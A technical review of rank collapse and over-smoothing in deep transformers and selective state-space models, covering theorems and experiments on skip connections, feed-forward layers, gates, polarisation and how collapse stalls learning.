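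The same limitation applies to Cirrincione's theorem on skip connections. The theorem covers a layer X + attention(X) without a feed-forward layer, and states that the layer increases the rank of almost every token matrix below full rank. "Almost every" must mean almost every matrix of a given rank, since matrices below full rank have zero volume among all matrices. Identical tokens are one exception, since the layer keeps them identical.

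The theorem rules out permanent low rank in typical cases, but the increase can be arbitrarily small. A lower bound on μ relative to token length would be more informative.

### What feed-forward layers contribute

The effect of a feed-forward layer f on the collapse bound depends on its Lipschitz constant, the smallest number ℓ for which

```
‖f(x) − f(y)‖  ≤  ℓ ‖x − y‖          for all x and y
```

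This is the most that f can stretch the distance between two inputs. Dong and colleagues place a feed-forward layer after attention, which changes their cubic bound to

```
‖R_new‖  ≤  ℓ c ‖R‖³
```

The bound guarantees collapse only if the initial deviation is below 1/√(ℓc). With ℓ = 100, the tokens must start ten times closer together than with ℓ = 1. Dong and colleagues conclude that more powerful feed-forward layers slow the collapse, but warn that a large ℓ can also make a model more sensitive to input disturbances.

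A larger ℓ only weakens the guarantee of collapse. It is an upper bound on how much the layer can stretch the distances between tokens, and the layer may stretch the tokens it actually receives by much less. For example, the function 10 · max(x, 0) has a Lipschitz constant of 10 but maps both −1 and −2 to zero.

Feed-forward layers can make tokens more alike. The common activation function ReLU, max(x, 0), produces no negative values, so its output vectors tend to point in similar directions. If two tokens are perpendicular and the layer is wide, with random weights and no biases, their outputs have a cosine similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32. Without skip connections, the similarity rises to 0.49 after a second such layer and 0.60 after a third.

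Everett shows why the second weight matrix in a feed-forward block helps. If each block had only one matrix followed by ReLU, the shared parts of successive outputs would point in similar directions and accumulate on the skip path until one direction dominated. A random second matrix turns each block's shared part in a new direction, so the squared length of their sum grows linearly with the number of blocks rather than quadratically.

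When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from trained BERT, Albert and XLNet models, the feed-forward layers did little to slow the collapse. But the removal gave these layers inputs unlike any they were trained on, so the tests may underestimate how much they can slow it in a model trained without skip connections.

Dong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, giving it the correct current positions at every step. They then fed its own predictions back in, which is equivalent to stacking the same layer many times. With attention alone, the two points converged instead of following their arcs. Adding a feed-forward layer or a skip connection stopped or drastically slowed this convergence, as did widening the model from 32 to 128 dimensions.

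Cirrincione argues that transformers need feed-forward layers to compute nonlinear features that attention cannot produce, rather than to prevent rank collapse. Skip connections already prevent collapse in the sense of exact rank. This corrects a view that Dong and colleagues did not quite hold, since they called skip connections "crucial" and said only that feed-forward layers help.

The supporting argument is also weak. Cirrincione points out that attention is approximately linear near any given input, but so is every smooth function, including a feed-forward layer with GELU activation. The claim that feed-forward layers are "sufficient" to prevent collapse also needs qualifying, because they cannot separate identical tokens, and whether they separate nearly identical ones depends on their weights.

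Cirrincione derives a design rule from the same analysis. If the attention output has rank r, the hidden width of the feed-forward layer should be at least 2d − r. For BERT-base, where d is 768, this gives 768 if r is 768 and 1,512 if r is 24. The actual width is 3,072, which exceeds both minimums, so on this account exact rank does not explain it.

### A guarantee that requires an enormous skip connection

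Arangath Joseph and colleagues prove a lower bound on the deviation after K layers. They multiply the skip path by a constant λ and apply LayerNorm after the sum:

```
X_new  =  LN( λ X + M X W_V )

μ(X_K)²  ≥  a^K μ(X_0)²
```

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share of μ² that each layer is certain to preserve. The bound covers attention and state-space layers alike, with W_V equal to the identity in the latter. Let C be the largest Frobenius norm of M in any layer, and S the largest Frobenius norm of W_V. For positive λ, the two conditions are

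```
λ  >  (a + √a) S C / (1 − a)

μ(X_0)²  ≥  b  =  (1/a^K) · 2 λ n d S C / ( λ² − a (S C + λ)² )
```

Arangath Joseph and colleagues suggest a = 0.9999 for a 64-layer Mamba model. The bound then preserves at least 99.4% of the initial μ². With S = C = 1, the first condition becomes

```
λ  >  (0.9999 + 0.99995) / 0.0001  =  19,998.5
```

At λ = 20,000, the tokens keep their differences because each layer is almost the identity and the network barely processes them. If the mixing output is at most as long as the token, as in attention with value weights that do not stretch vectors, each layer changes the token's direction by at most about 1/20,000 of its length. All 64 layers together change it by no more than about 0.3%.

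Loose estimates do not fully explain this requirement, because a guarantee for every possible model must also cover uniform attention with identity value weights. In that case, a layer multiplies the mean by λ + 1 and the deviation by λ. For nearly identical tokens, μ² is therefore multiplied by (λ/(λ + 1))², which reaches 0.9999 only at λ ≈ 20,000. With a = 0.25, the first condition would allow λ slightly above 1, close to the usual value, but the guaranteed share after 12 layers would be about 0.00000006.

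Setting S = C = 1 is also optimistic. The Frobenius norm of the identity matrix is √d, not 1, and Arangath Joseph and colleagues set C to √n for attention. With d = 768, n = 128 and identity value weights, the first condition requires λ above 6 million.

The second condition is harder still. If every token has length one, then

```
μ(X_0)²  =  n (1 − ‖x̄‖²)  ≤  n
```

so b must not exceed n. But at λ = 20,000, with S = C = 1 and 64 layers, b is about 13,400 · n · d. For d = 768, this is ten million times the largest value that μ² can take. Since the denominator of b is smaller than λ²(1 − a), the condition can hold only if

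```
λ  >  2 d S C / ( a^K (1 − a) )
```

which is about 15.5 million for these values. A smaller a weakens the guarantee but does not help much. Even with the most favourable choice, a = 64/65, λ must be about 270,000, and the bound then preserves only 37% of μ². The factor 1/a^K also grows with depth, so no fixed λ satisfies the condition for every number of layers, although the theorem is stated for all K.

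The proof also wrongly assumes that dividing each token by its own length leaves at least as much deviation as dividing all tokens by the greatest length. The tokens (1, 0) and (2, 0) become identical when each is divided by its own length, but remain different when both are divided by 2. The theorem's conclusion is still true for tokens of length one, because whenever the second condition holds, λ is so large that no layer can turn a token far enough to violate the bound.

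Arangath Joseph and colleagues found that much smaller values of λ than their condition requires were enough in practice, and they call the condition too conservative. They ran 32 Wikipedia excerpts through pretrained ALBERT with different values of λ, and measured μ relative to the size of the output in the last layer. When λ was close to zero, the tokens were nearly identical despite LayerNorm. Moderate values prevented this, and increasing λ further made little difference. They ran the same test on Mamba-2 and got a similar result.

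Negative values of λ preserved more deviation than positive ones. A layer with negative λ computes −(|λ| X − M X W_V), so it subtracts the mixed tokens from the originals. This subtraction resembles the sharpening that negative value weights produce, and may explain the result.

ALBERT's weights had been trained with a skip strength of λ = 1, and the test did not measure whether the altered model could still predict text. A separate experiment measured the accuracy of two kinds of transformer and two kinds of state-space model trained with learnable λ to classify images and recall stored pairs. It was generally similar to the accuracy with λ = 1, and sometimes higher. Learning λ therefore seems harmless, but the experiment does not show that any gain came from preventing collapse.

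## Collapse in state-space models

A recurrence makes neighbouring tokens alike because it carries part of each token forward into the next position. The simplest case is a memory of one number that keeps half of its old value and takes the other half from the current input:

```
h_t = ½ h_{t-1} + ½ x_t

input      1       −1       1        −1
memory     0.5     −0.25    0.375    −0.3125
```

The inputs change by 2 at every step, but the memory soon alternates only between about 1/3 and −1/3. A constant input of 1 would raise the memory toward 1. The layer suppresses fast changes along the sequence and lets slow ones through.

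Each of these layers divides the alternating pattern by three, so stacking 24 of them with nothing in between leaves less than a hundred-billionth of it. A wave that repeats every 100 tokens still has 91% of its size after all 24. Neighbouring tokens become almost identical, which is over-smoothing, but this is not yet rank collapse because tokens 50 positions apart can remain very different.

Wang, Cai and colleagues prove that a continuous-time S4 layer is always a low-pass filter, by which they mean that its response falls to zero as the frequency rises. This is weaker than the property that the low-pass argument ascribes to attention, where only the constant part survives. For example, let two memory numbers fade at rates 1 and 2, and let the readout weigh them by 1 and −2. The response at frequency ω is

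```
1/(iω + 1) − 2/(iω + 2)  =  −iω / ((iω + 1)(iω + 2))
```

which is zero at ω = 0. The layer meets the definition, yet it removes the constant part completely, so repeating it would not pull the tokens towards a shared mean.

### Small A forgets, large A blurs

Two further theorems by Wang and colleagues also cover selective models such as Mamba. They write the recurrence as

```
h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + Δ_t b_t
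```

where b_t encodes the current token and Δ_t sets how strongly the layer writes it into memory. A_t is diagonal, with entries between 0 and 1. Let A_max be the largest of these entries over all positions, and A_min the smallest.

Their recency theorem limits how much a token at position s can influence the output at a later position t:

```
| ∂y_t / ∂x_s |  ≤  C · A_max^(t−s)
```

The token can affect position t only through the memory, which multiplies the token's contribution by another factor of A at every step. With A_max = 0.9, the bound halves about every 7 tokens, and with A_max = 0.999, about every 700. The theorem therefore rules out long memory only if A_max stays well below 1.

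In Mamba models of several sizes, the measured influence did fade exponentially with distance, both before and during training. Wang and colleagues also planted false statements such as "The capital of France is Madrid" in long documents and asked about them. Mamba-Codestral-7B retrieved the statements more reliably when they were near the end of a document than when they were near the beginning, while the accuracy of the transformer Mistral-7B hardly depended on position. This comparison is weaker evidence than the influence measurements because the two models differ in more than their mixing layers.

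Their smoothing theorem compares the memory states with the encoded tokens. For a sequence of n tokens,

```
max |h_t − h_s|  ≤  ( 1 − A_min^(n−1) ) · max |b_t − b_s|
```

where each maximum runs over all pairs of positions and all memory entries. The theorem requires A_t + Δ_t ≤ 1, and the encoded inputs to each memory entry must not all lie on the same side of zero.

Suppose a memory entry has its lowest value at position s and its highest at a later position t. The entry keeps at least a fraction A_min of its value at each step, so at least a fraction A_min^(t−s) of the low value remains at t. The rest comes from the inputs, so the entry can move at most a fraction 1 − A_min^(t−s) of the distance from its low value to the largest input. The same argument applies if the highest value comes first.

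Wang and colleagues add that the condition on the signs is unnecessary if A_t + Δ_t equals 1. This is wrong if the memory starts empty. With A_t = Δ_t = 1/2, two identical inputs of 1 produce different memory states, 0.5 and 0.75.

The guaranteed shrinkage is very small in long sequences. For 1,000 tokens and A_min = 0.9, the factor differs from 1 only in the 46th decimal place. No better bound is possible for slowly changing inputs, because 500 inputs of 1 followed by 500 inputs of −1 move the memory across almost its whole range. For the same length but A_min = 0.999, the factor is 0.63.

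Together, the theorems describe a dilemma. In the averaging memory h_t = A h_{t-1} + (1 − A) x_t, raising A preserves old tokens but blurs the current one:

| A | Share of a token's influence left after 100 steps | Share of an alternating input that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 82% |
| 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.5% |

A memory with several entries could avoid this problem by using a small A in one entry and a large A in another. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba mostly does not do this. In over 60% of its channels, the largest and smallest values of A (A_max and A_min) differed by less than 0.5.

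The parametrisation may be partly responsible. Mamba computes A_t as exp(Δ_t A), where A is a list of learned negative numbers that start as integers, and all memory entries of a channel share the same Δ_t. If the integers are −1 to −16, a step size of 0.01 gives values of A_t from 0.99 down to 0.85, and a step size of 1 gives values from 0.37 down to almost zero. The widest range possible with a single step size is about 0.83 to 0.05.

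### From one memory to many layers

The smoothing theorem is about memory states inside one layer. Wang and colleagues infer that the token vectors will also collapse over many layers, but the readout C_t, the gate and the skip connection come between one layer's memory and the next layer's. In a selective model, C_t depends on the current token, so equal memory states can produce different outputs. For example, if two positions both hold the memory (1, 1), the readouts (1, 0) and (1, −1) give outputs of 1 and 0.

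*Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) found a similar contrast in a pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters. The final memory states of unrelated sentences, averaged over the 16 memory entries of each channel, had a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999. A classifier trained on these states to judge whether sentences were grammatical gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. Classifiers trained on the layer's outputs did better, with a correlation of about 0.25 between predicted and correct labels.

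The comparison is between sentences, not between the tokens of one sentence, so it does not measure rank collapse. The memory states also carried information, since the classifier that used them reached 79.0% accuracy on a sentiment task. That would be impossible if the states were effectively constant, as Wagh and Singh conclude they were. A large shared offset with small, informative differences would explain both results. Averaging the 16 entries may also have removed differences that C_t could have read out.

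The claim that SSMs smooth faster than transformers is less well supported. Wang and colleagues raise their factor to the power L for L layers and compare it with the bound of Wu and colleagues for masked attention. In that bound they use the sequence length as the radius of the attention graph, but an ordinary causal mask has radius one. Even with the correct radius, comparing two upper bounds would not show which model smooths faster.

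### More layers help, then hurt

Depth can compensate for recency bias. A single averaging layer gives the current token the most weight, but in the stack of 24 layers, the tokens that contribute most to an output lie about 23 positions back. If depth also causes smoothing, adding layers should help at first and then do harm.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training Mamba language models with 16, 24, 32, 48, 64 or 72 layers, using contexts of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. They adjusted the width so that the models of each depth had between 140 and 550 million parameters. With the longer context, deeper models generally predicted text better, but the gain levelled off between 32 and 48 layers and reversed at 64 and 72. With the shorter context, adding layers helped little, and models with more than 48 layers did worse than those with 16.

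The dilemma predicts this pattern, including the greater tolerance for depth at longer contexts, since the smoothing factor moves towards 1 as n grows. But the experiment compared prediction losses, not token similarity, and other explanations are possible. At the same number of parameters, a model with 72 layers is only about half as wide as one with 16. Deep, narrow networks may also be harder to train for reasons unrelated to smoothing. A deep model's additional reach is more useful in a longer context, which could explain the greater tolerance without any change in smoothing.

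### Polarisation

Wang and colleagues respond to the dilemma by fixing one memory entry at A = 1 and another at A = 0 in every channel, which they call polarisation. The first entry sums all inputs without decay, and the second holds only the current token. In Mamba, this only requires putting a 0 and a −1,000 in the learned list, because exp(0) is 1 and exp(−1,000 Δ_t) is practically zero.

They tested polarisation on associative recall, where a model reads a list of random key-value pairs and must then return the value that belongs to each queried key. The test sequences were 1,024 tokens long. Accuracy in per cent was:

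| Fixed entries | Layers | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 256 pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 98.4 | 81.8 | 36.0 | 72.1 |
| None | 4 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 33.5 | 71.6 |
| A = 1 | 2 | 99.8 | 94.7 | 56.4 | 83.6 |
| A = 0 | 2 | 98.4 | 81.4 | 36.6 | 72.1 |
| A = 0 | 4 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| Both | 2 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 54.7 | 83.2 |
| Both | 4 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 81.6 | 93.4 |

Going from two to four layers did not help ordinary Mamba, but it raised average accuracy by nine points with the zero entry (the rows with A = 0). The zero entry made no difference at two layers, so it seems to remove an obstacle that appears with depth, as the smoothing explanation predicts.

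The table has no four-layer model with only the A = 1 entry, so it does not show how much the zero entry contributed to the best result. The zero entry also gives the readout a clean copy of the current token, which might help a deeper model match keys whether or not its tokens were becoming alike.

### A collapse theorem for selective layers

Arangath Joseph and colleagues prove a theorem about depth itself. They study layers in the style of Mamba-2, with LayerNorm but without gates or skip connections, whose mixing matrix is

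```
M_ij = α^(i−j) · x_iᵀ W x_j          for j ≤ i
```

Here W combines the weights that produce B and C, and α is a fixed decay of at most 1. As in attention, the weight between two tokens depends on how well they match, but there is no softmax.

Two tokens of length one, at an angle θ to each other, show how such a layer makes tokens alike. If α is 1 and W is the identity matrix, the first token keeps its direction and the second becomes

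```
cos θ · x_1 + x_2
```

If θ is the angle between x_1 and another token, each layer doubles the other token's component along x_1 from cos θ to 2 cos θ and leaves its perpendicular component at sin θ. This halves tan θ, and LayerNorm then restores the token's length. Tokens that start 60 degrees apart are 0.1 degrees apart after ten layers.

For n tokens and K layers that all have the same weights, the theorem states that

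```
μ(X_K)  ≤  √n · ( 1 − c² w_min² α^(2n) )^K
```

where w_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of W. It assumes that w_min is positive, that every pair of tokens starts with a cosine of at least c > 0, and that every row of M sums to at least 1.

The proof also assumes that the largest eigenvalue w_max is at most 1/n, which contradicts the condition on the row sums. The first row of M has only one nonzero entry, x_1ᵀ W x_1, which cannot exceed w_max because x_1 is a unit vector. The row would therefore have to sum to at least 1 and at most 1/n, which is possible only when n = 1, so the theorem as proved does not cover sequences longer than one token.

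The proof also wrongly assumes that x_iᵀ W x_j is at least w_min times the cosine of the two tokens. For example, if W is diagonal with entries 1 and 10, the tokens (0.89, 0.45) and (0.89, −0.45) have a cosine of 0.6, but x_iᵀ W x_j is about −1.2.

A version of the result does hold when W is a positive multiple of the identity matrix. LayerNorm cancels any rescaling of a row of M, so we can divide each row by its sum without changing the output. The layer then computes weighted averages in which every token gives the first one a weight of at least

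```
ε = c α^(n−1) / n
```

Wu and colleagues' argument for attention with LayerNorm now applies. Each layer multiplies the gap between 1 and the smallest cosine by at most 1 − ε², so all tokens converge. The guaranteed rate is very slow. With 128 tokens, c = 0.5 and α = 0.99, the gap is only guaranteed to shrink by about one part in a million per layer.

A skip connection of strength λ changes the two-token example less than one might expect. With LayerNorm after the sum, each layer multiplies tan θ by

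```
(1 + λ) / (2 + λ)
```

For the usual λ = 1 this is 2/3, so tokens that start 60 degrees apart are 1.7 degrees apart after ten layers. Arangath Joseph and colleagues show that the tokens collapse for every λ above −3/2 and stay apart below it. At λ = −3, for example, tan θ doubles in each layer and the tokens approach a right angle. Large positive values of λ slow the collapse but don't prevent it, which is consistent with the paper's general lower bound for finite depth.

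### What shrinks doubly exponentially

Without LayerNorm, Arangath Joseph and colleagues obtain a doubly exponential rate. M contains X twice, and multiplying it by X makes the output cubic in X. Since α is at most 1, this gives

```
‖X_new‖_F  ≤  ‖W‖_F · ‖X‖_F³
```

Their own version has an extra factor of √n. If the tokens and weights are small enough, applying this bound repeatedly gives the exponent 3^K, as in Dong and colleagues' theorem. For a recurrence whose M does not depend on the input, the corresponding bound is only exponential.

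The bound for state-space models applies to the whole token matrix, whereas the cubic bound for attention applies to the tokens' deviation from their mean. The state-space theorem therefore describes vectors that vanish, and these need not become alike. For example, if the tokens are (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) and W is the identity, one layer turns them into (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001), and the next shrinks them to a length of 10⁻⁹. The deviation μ vanishes doubly exponentially, but the tokens remain perpendicular and the normalised distance E stays at 1. If the tokens start at length 10, they grow as fast as the shorter ones shrink.

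The bound for input-independent recurrences has the same limitation. Mixing matrices with a Frobenius norm below 1 are sufficient for μ to vanish, but not necessary. The matrix in the three-token example from the first section has a norm of 1.06 and still makes the tokens identical. Arangath Joseph and colleagues nevertheless use the bound to explain why S4D, a version of S4, showed no collapse in a 32-layer image classifier even after they removed its skip connections and LayerNorm. They say that collapse requires norms below 1, and that S4D's matrices had larger norms.

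### Mamba-2 without its gates

None of these theorems include gates, which could matter a great deal. A gate depends on the token's own vector, so it can restore differences that mixing has removed, as long as the layer's inputs were not identical. For example, suppose mixing gives two tokens the same output (1, 1). If their gates are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the gated outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular.

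Arangath Joseph and colleagues removed gates and LayerNorm from a pretrained Mamba-2 model with two billion parameters and 64 layers, and measured μ relative to the size of each layer's output on 32 Wikipedia excerpts:

| | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| With gates | No collapse | No collapse, but a sudden rise |
| Without gates | Falls towards zero, especially in later layers | Falls at first, then rises steeply |

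In another test, they replaced the gates with a skip connection of adjustable strength λ. The tokens collapsed when λ was close to zero and at the usual value of 1. Larger positive or negative values prevented the collapse.

These tests show that the gates matter in this model, but not that Mamba-2 tends to collapse. The intact model did not collapse. Its weights were trained together with the gates, and removing the gates changes the input to every later layer. A model trained without gates might have learned weights that keep the tokens apart.

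The input may also be a problem. Arangath Joseph and colleagues split the Wikipedia excerpts with BERT's tokenizer, whose vocabulary differs from Mamba-2's. If they passed BERT's token IDs to Mamba-2 unchanged, the model received unrelated word pieces instead of the original text.

### Tokens that vanish or diverge

As with attention, we can treat depth as continuous time and follow the tokens as moving particles. Vo, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the Token Dynamics of Deep Selective State Space Models*, did this for Mamba layers with skip connections but without normalisation. Their proofs cover tokens that consist of a single number. The first token then moves according to

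```
dx_1/dt = g x_1³ Δ(x_1)          Δ(x) = log(1 + e^(s x))
```

where g is the product of the weights that produce B and C, and s is the weight that sets the step size. Later tokens also receive contributions from earlier ones. Since Δ is always positive, the sign of g determines whether tokens shrink or grow:

| Sign of g | Starting values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Any except zero | All tokens shrink to zero, at a rate of 1/√t |
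| Positive | s x is negative for every token | All tokens grow without limit, but slowly |
| Positive | s x is positive for some token | A token reaches infinity in finite time |

When the tokens shrink to zero, μ does too, but again the tokens do not become alike. Vo and colleagues prove that each token keeps its sign. The tokens' relative sizes also settle at different values. If the memory's decay parameter is 1, the second token ends up about 0.71 times as large as the first. This model cannot be used to study loss of rank, because its token matrix has only one column and so has rank one from the start.

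For tokens with many features, Vo and colleagues conjecture that the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the weight product play the role of g. They trained Mamba on WikiText-103 with different restrictions on the eigenvalues of that product. Perplexity was 17.28 with only negative eigenvalues, 16.82 with both signs and 16.66 with only positive ones. This order matches their prediction, but the differences are small, and normalisation in a complete model prevents tokens from vanishing or diverging as the theory describes.

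### Attraction to the first token

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat et al., 2026) adds normalisation and allows any number of features. The tokens move on a sphere, so they cannot vanish or diverge. If all features share the same step size and decay, the first token stays fixed. If W is also symmetric and x_1ᵀ W x_1 is positive, all other tokens converge exponentially to x_1 or −x_1 from almost every starting position.

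With two tokens and W equal to the identity, the angle between them changes according to

```
dθ/dt = −k sin θ cos θ          k > 0
```

If the angle between the two tokens starts below 90 degrees, it shrinks to zero. If it starts above 90 degrees, the cosine is negative, so the mixing weight is also negative and pushes the second token away from the first until they point in opposite directions. An angle of exactly 90 degrees is an unstable equilibrium. Causal attention with identity value weights does not push tokens into opposite directions, because its mixing weights are never negative.

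Either way, the token matrix approaches rank one. The tokens become identical only if they all end on the same side. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues prove that this happens when x_iᵀ W x_j is positive for every pair of initial tokens. Their theorem includes a skip connection, so a skip connection alone does not prevent collapse in the limit of infinite depth. The theorem also allows weights that change with depth if they converge exponentially to fixed values, which the weights of a trained model need not do.

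If features have different step sizes, the first token moves too. In simulations with random weights, 94 of 100 first tokens converged to a vector with a single nonzero entry. The theorem that predicts this for more than two features requires the step-size weights to match the signs of the first token's starting entries. Trained weights cannot adapt to each input, so the simulations are better evidence for this convergence than the theorem.

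The test on a complete model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, was less direct. Its mixing matrices concentrated on the first token in later layers, which Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues interpret as confirmation of their theory. But their theorems are about token vectors, and a large weight on the first token does not show that the other tokens' vectors have moved towards that token's vector. Gates and feed-forward layers could keep them apart.

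Heavy weights on the first token are compatible with the recency theorem if A stays close enough to 1 over the whole text and the first token's contribution to the memory is large enough.

### Newer recurrences and hybrids

The theorems of Wang and colleagues require a diagonal A, which many recent designs no longer have. *V-CoLA* (2026) describes DeltaNet as first erasing the memory's content along the current key and then writing the new value there. With full erasure and a key k of length one, the update multiplies the old memory by I − k kᵀ, which has eigenvalue 0 along the key and 1 in every direction orthogonal to it. The update therefore resembles polarisation, except that the current token determines which direction to clear.

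*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) adds a separate decay for each channel and separate gates for erasing and writing. The decay restores some forgetting in directions that the key does not affect. These features ease the tradeoff between forgetting and blurring within one layer but do not rule out collapse over many layers.

Hybrid models complicate the theory further. The hybrid version of *Gated DeltaNet-2* alternates recurrence with sliding-window attention, with a feed-forward layer after each. The recurrence summarises the distant past, and the attention layer compares nearby tokens exactly. Kimi-Linear and Qwen3.5 also interleave recurrence with softmax attention. Full attention can retrieve distant tokens directly, so a hybrid needs less depth to overcome recency bias. But attention also averages tokens with positive weights, which a recurrence need not do, so adding it could either reduce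 or increase smoothing.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* compares five types of recurrence at two model sizes, with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 24 full attention layers among 24 mixing layers. This comparison could settle the question if it measured token similarity, but it tracks only the size of the largest activations. In DeltaNet hybrids with two attention layers, the first token's activations peaked immediately before an attention layer in over 99% of cases.

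If measurements include the first token, such peaks could make a hybrid's effective rank appear to drop before each attention layer and recover afterwards, even if the other tokens have not changed.

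## How collapse stops learning, and whether it can be undone

When all tokens in a layer are identical, attention cannot learn which of them to attend to, because the output is the same however the layer distributes its attention. Changing the query and key weights therefore has no effect on the output. If the tokens are nearly identical, the effect is very small. For example, if two tokens have the values 1.01 and 0.99, moving all the attention from one to the other changes the output by 0.02.

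Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) proved that the gradients of the query and key weights are zero when all tokens are identical. A collapsed layer therefore gets no signal to change the attention pattern that keeps its tokens alike.

### Why the query and key gradients vanish

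Let s_ij be the score of token i for token j, v_j the value vector of token j, and o_i the output for token i. Differentiating the softmax gives

```
o_i  =  Σ_j M_ij v_j

∂o_i / ∂s_ij  =  M_ij (v_j − o_i)
```

Raising a score moves the output towards that token's value vector, by an amount proportional to the distance between them. If all value vectors are equal, this distance is zero. With ℒ for the loss, the chain rule gives the gradient of the query weights:

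```
g_ij  =  M_ij (v_j − o_i) · ∂ℒ/∂o_i

∂ℒ/∂W_Q  =  (1/√d_k) Σ_ij g_ij x_i k_jᵀ
         =  (1/√d_k) Σ_ij g_ij x_i (k_j − k̄)ᵀ
```

The last line subtracts the mean key k̄, which changes nothing because the g_ij in each row sum to zero. The differences between tokens therefore enter the gradient twice, through the values and through the keys. If the tokens move ten times closer together, the gradient shrinks about a hundredfold. The same holds for the key weights. The gradient of the value weights does not shrink this way, because it depends on averages of the tokens, not their differences.

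The theorem assumes uniform attention, which identical tokens produce. A rank-one token matrix has zero covariance only if its rows are identical, though Noci and colleagues suggest that every rank-one matrix does. The proportional tokens (3, 2), (6, 4) and (9, 6) form a rank-one matrix, but their value vectors generally differ, so attention can still learn to choose between them.

The argument does not apply directly to state-space layers. The rows of their mixing matrices need not sum to one, so changing B or C can change the magnitude of the output even when all tokens are identical. The training experiments below all use transformers.

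For random tokens with an average cosine similarity of ρ, Noci and colleagues calculate how strongly a layer's output depends on its weights. The expected squared sizes of the derivatives are

```
value weights:   σ² d² (1 + (n−1) ρ)
query weights:   σ⁶ d (n + d) (1 − ρ)² (n−1)/n
```

where σ² is the variance of the token entries. For 128 tokens with 512 entries each and a variance of one, the derivatives compare as follows:

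| Average cosine similarity | Size for query weights, relative to value weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 |

This imbalance may help explain why transformers usually need the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, a correction that plain gradient descent lacks. In a translation model with six encoder and six decoder layers, plain gradient descent reached a BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, of 31.4, compared with 35.4 for Adam. Noci and colleagues raised plain gradient descent's score to 35.7 by removing LayerNorm, scaling down each layer's contribution and multiplying the attention scores by 8.5, which enlarges the query and key gradients by the same factor. However, larger attention scores also make attention more selective, so the gain may not come from the gradients alone.

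### Scaling contributions by depth

The remedy that Noci and colleagues propose is to multiply each layer's contribution by a factor a before adding it to the skip path:

```
X_new  =  X + a M X W_V
```

With uniform attention and random value weights, as in the earlier comparison of Post-Norm and Pre-Norm, the deviations from the mean stay fixed while the mean token grows. Each layer now multiplies the expected squared length of the mean by 1 + a², so after L layers it has grown by

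```
a = 1:        2^L
a = 1/√L:     (1 + 1/L)^L  <  2.72
```

With 48 layers, the factor is about 280 trillion in the first case and 2.69 in the second. Setting a = 1/√L therefore keeps the mean from overwhelming the differences at any depth. If the contributions shrank more slowly with depth, the mean would grow without limit. If they shrank much faster, for example with a = 1/L, the untrained layers of a very deep network would have almost no combined effect.

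The proof also covers feed-forward layers if they are linear, because these stretch the mean and the deviations equally. It leaves out LayerNorm, but in simulations LayerNorm made little difference to token similarity when the contributions were scaled this way. During training, the model learned larger values of a, but its tokens did not become much more alike.

*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also finds that scaling by one over the square root of depth prevents collapse at initialisation. According to the same theory, dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, keeps token similarity below one too. But dropout makes tokens differ at random, so it can lower their similarity without preserving any information about the input.

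*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that an initial collapse prevents learning. Giorlandino and Goldt calculated which initial settings keep tokens distinct in a 60-layer BERT model. Weak skip connections lead to rank collapse, and large query and key weights lead to entropy collapse, in which each token attends to a few others chosen almost at random. They then trained two models with settings that cause rank collapse, two with settings that cause entropy collapse, and two with settings that avoid both, all on simple stories. The models that started in either kind of collapse failed to learn, while the others trained normally. The minimum skip strength needed to avoid rank collapse depends on depth, so a setting that works for a shallow model may not work for a deep one.

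A model can still learn when theory predicts that its gradients vanish. Giorlandino and Goldt find that query and key gradients vanish in the limit of infinitely long sequences whenever the initial query and key weights are below a critical size. But a transformer with one attention layer learned well from small initial weights, and its attention patterns became more varied during training. At ordinary sequence lengths, the gradients were evidently small but still large enough for the model to learn.

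The first layers of a deep network may also receive useful gradients even if the later ones have collapsed, because the tokens are still distinct when they enter the network. The first few updates could then undo the collapse. Noci and colleagues found that this was harder in deeper models, whose tokens were more alike at the start of training.

### When high learning rates bring collapse back

Tokens can become aligned during training even if a good initialization keeps them apart at first. Trochelmann and colleagues trained a 12-layer Post-Norm transformer with a high learning rate. Early in training, its tokens became aligned, the variance of the entries within each token vector grew, and the run diverged. Sufficiently scaling down the contributions of the attention and feed-forward layers reversed both the alignment and the growth in variance.

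The variance affects learning because, under Post-Norm, every gradient has to pass through LayerNorm on its way back to earlier layers. This includes the gradient along the skip path. If γ is LayerNorm's learned scale and σ(z) is the standard deviation of the entries of its input z, then

```
‖∂LN(z)/∂z‖  ≤  max |γ| / σ(z)
```

Suppose γ is 1 and each contribution is as large as the skip path and unrelated to it. Then σ(z) is √2, and the gradient along the skip path keeps at most 71% of its size at each LayerNorm. After the 24 LayerNorms of a 12-layer model, at most about 0.02% is left. Gradients that flow through the attention and feed-forward layers can make up for some of this loss.

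Alignment might itself cause the variance to grow. The average of many perpendicular vectors of equal length is shorter than each vector, whereas the average of identical vectors keeps their full length. Aligned tokens would therefore produce larger attention outputs, which would raise σ(z) and weaken the gradients. Trochelmann and colleagues observed only that alignment and variance rose together, so the direction of cause and effect remains open.

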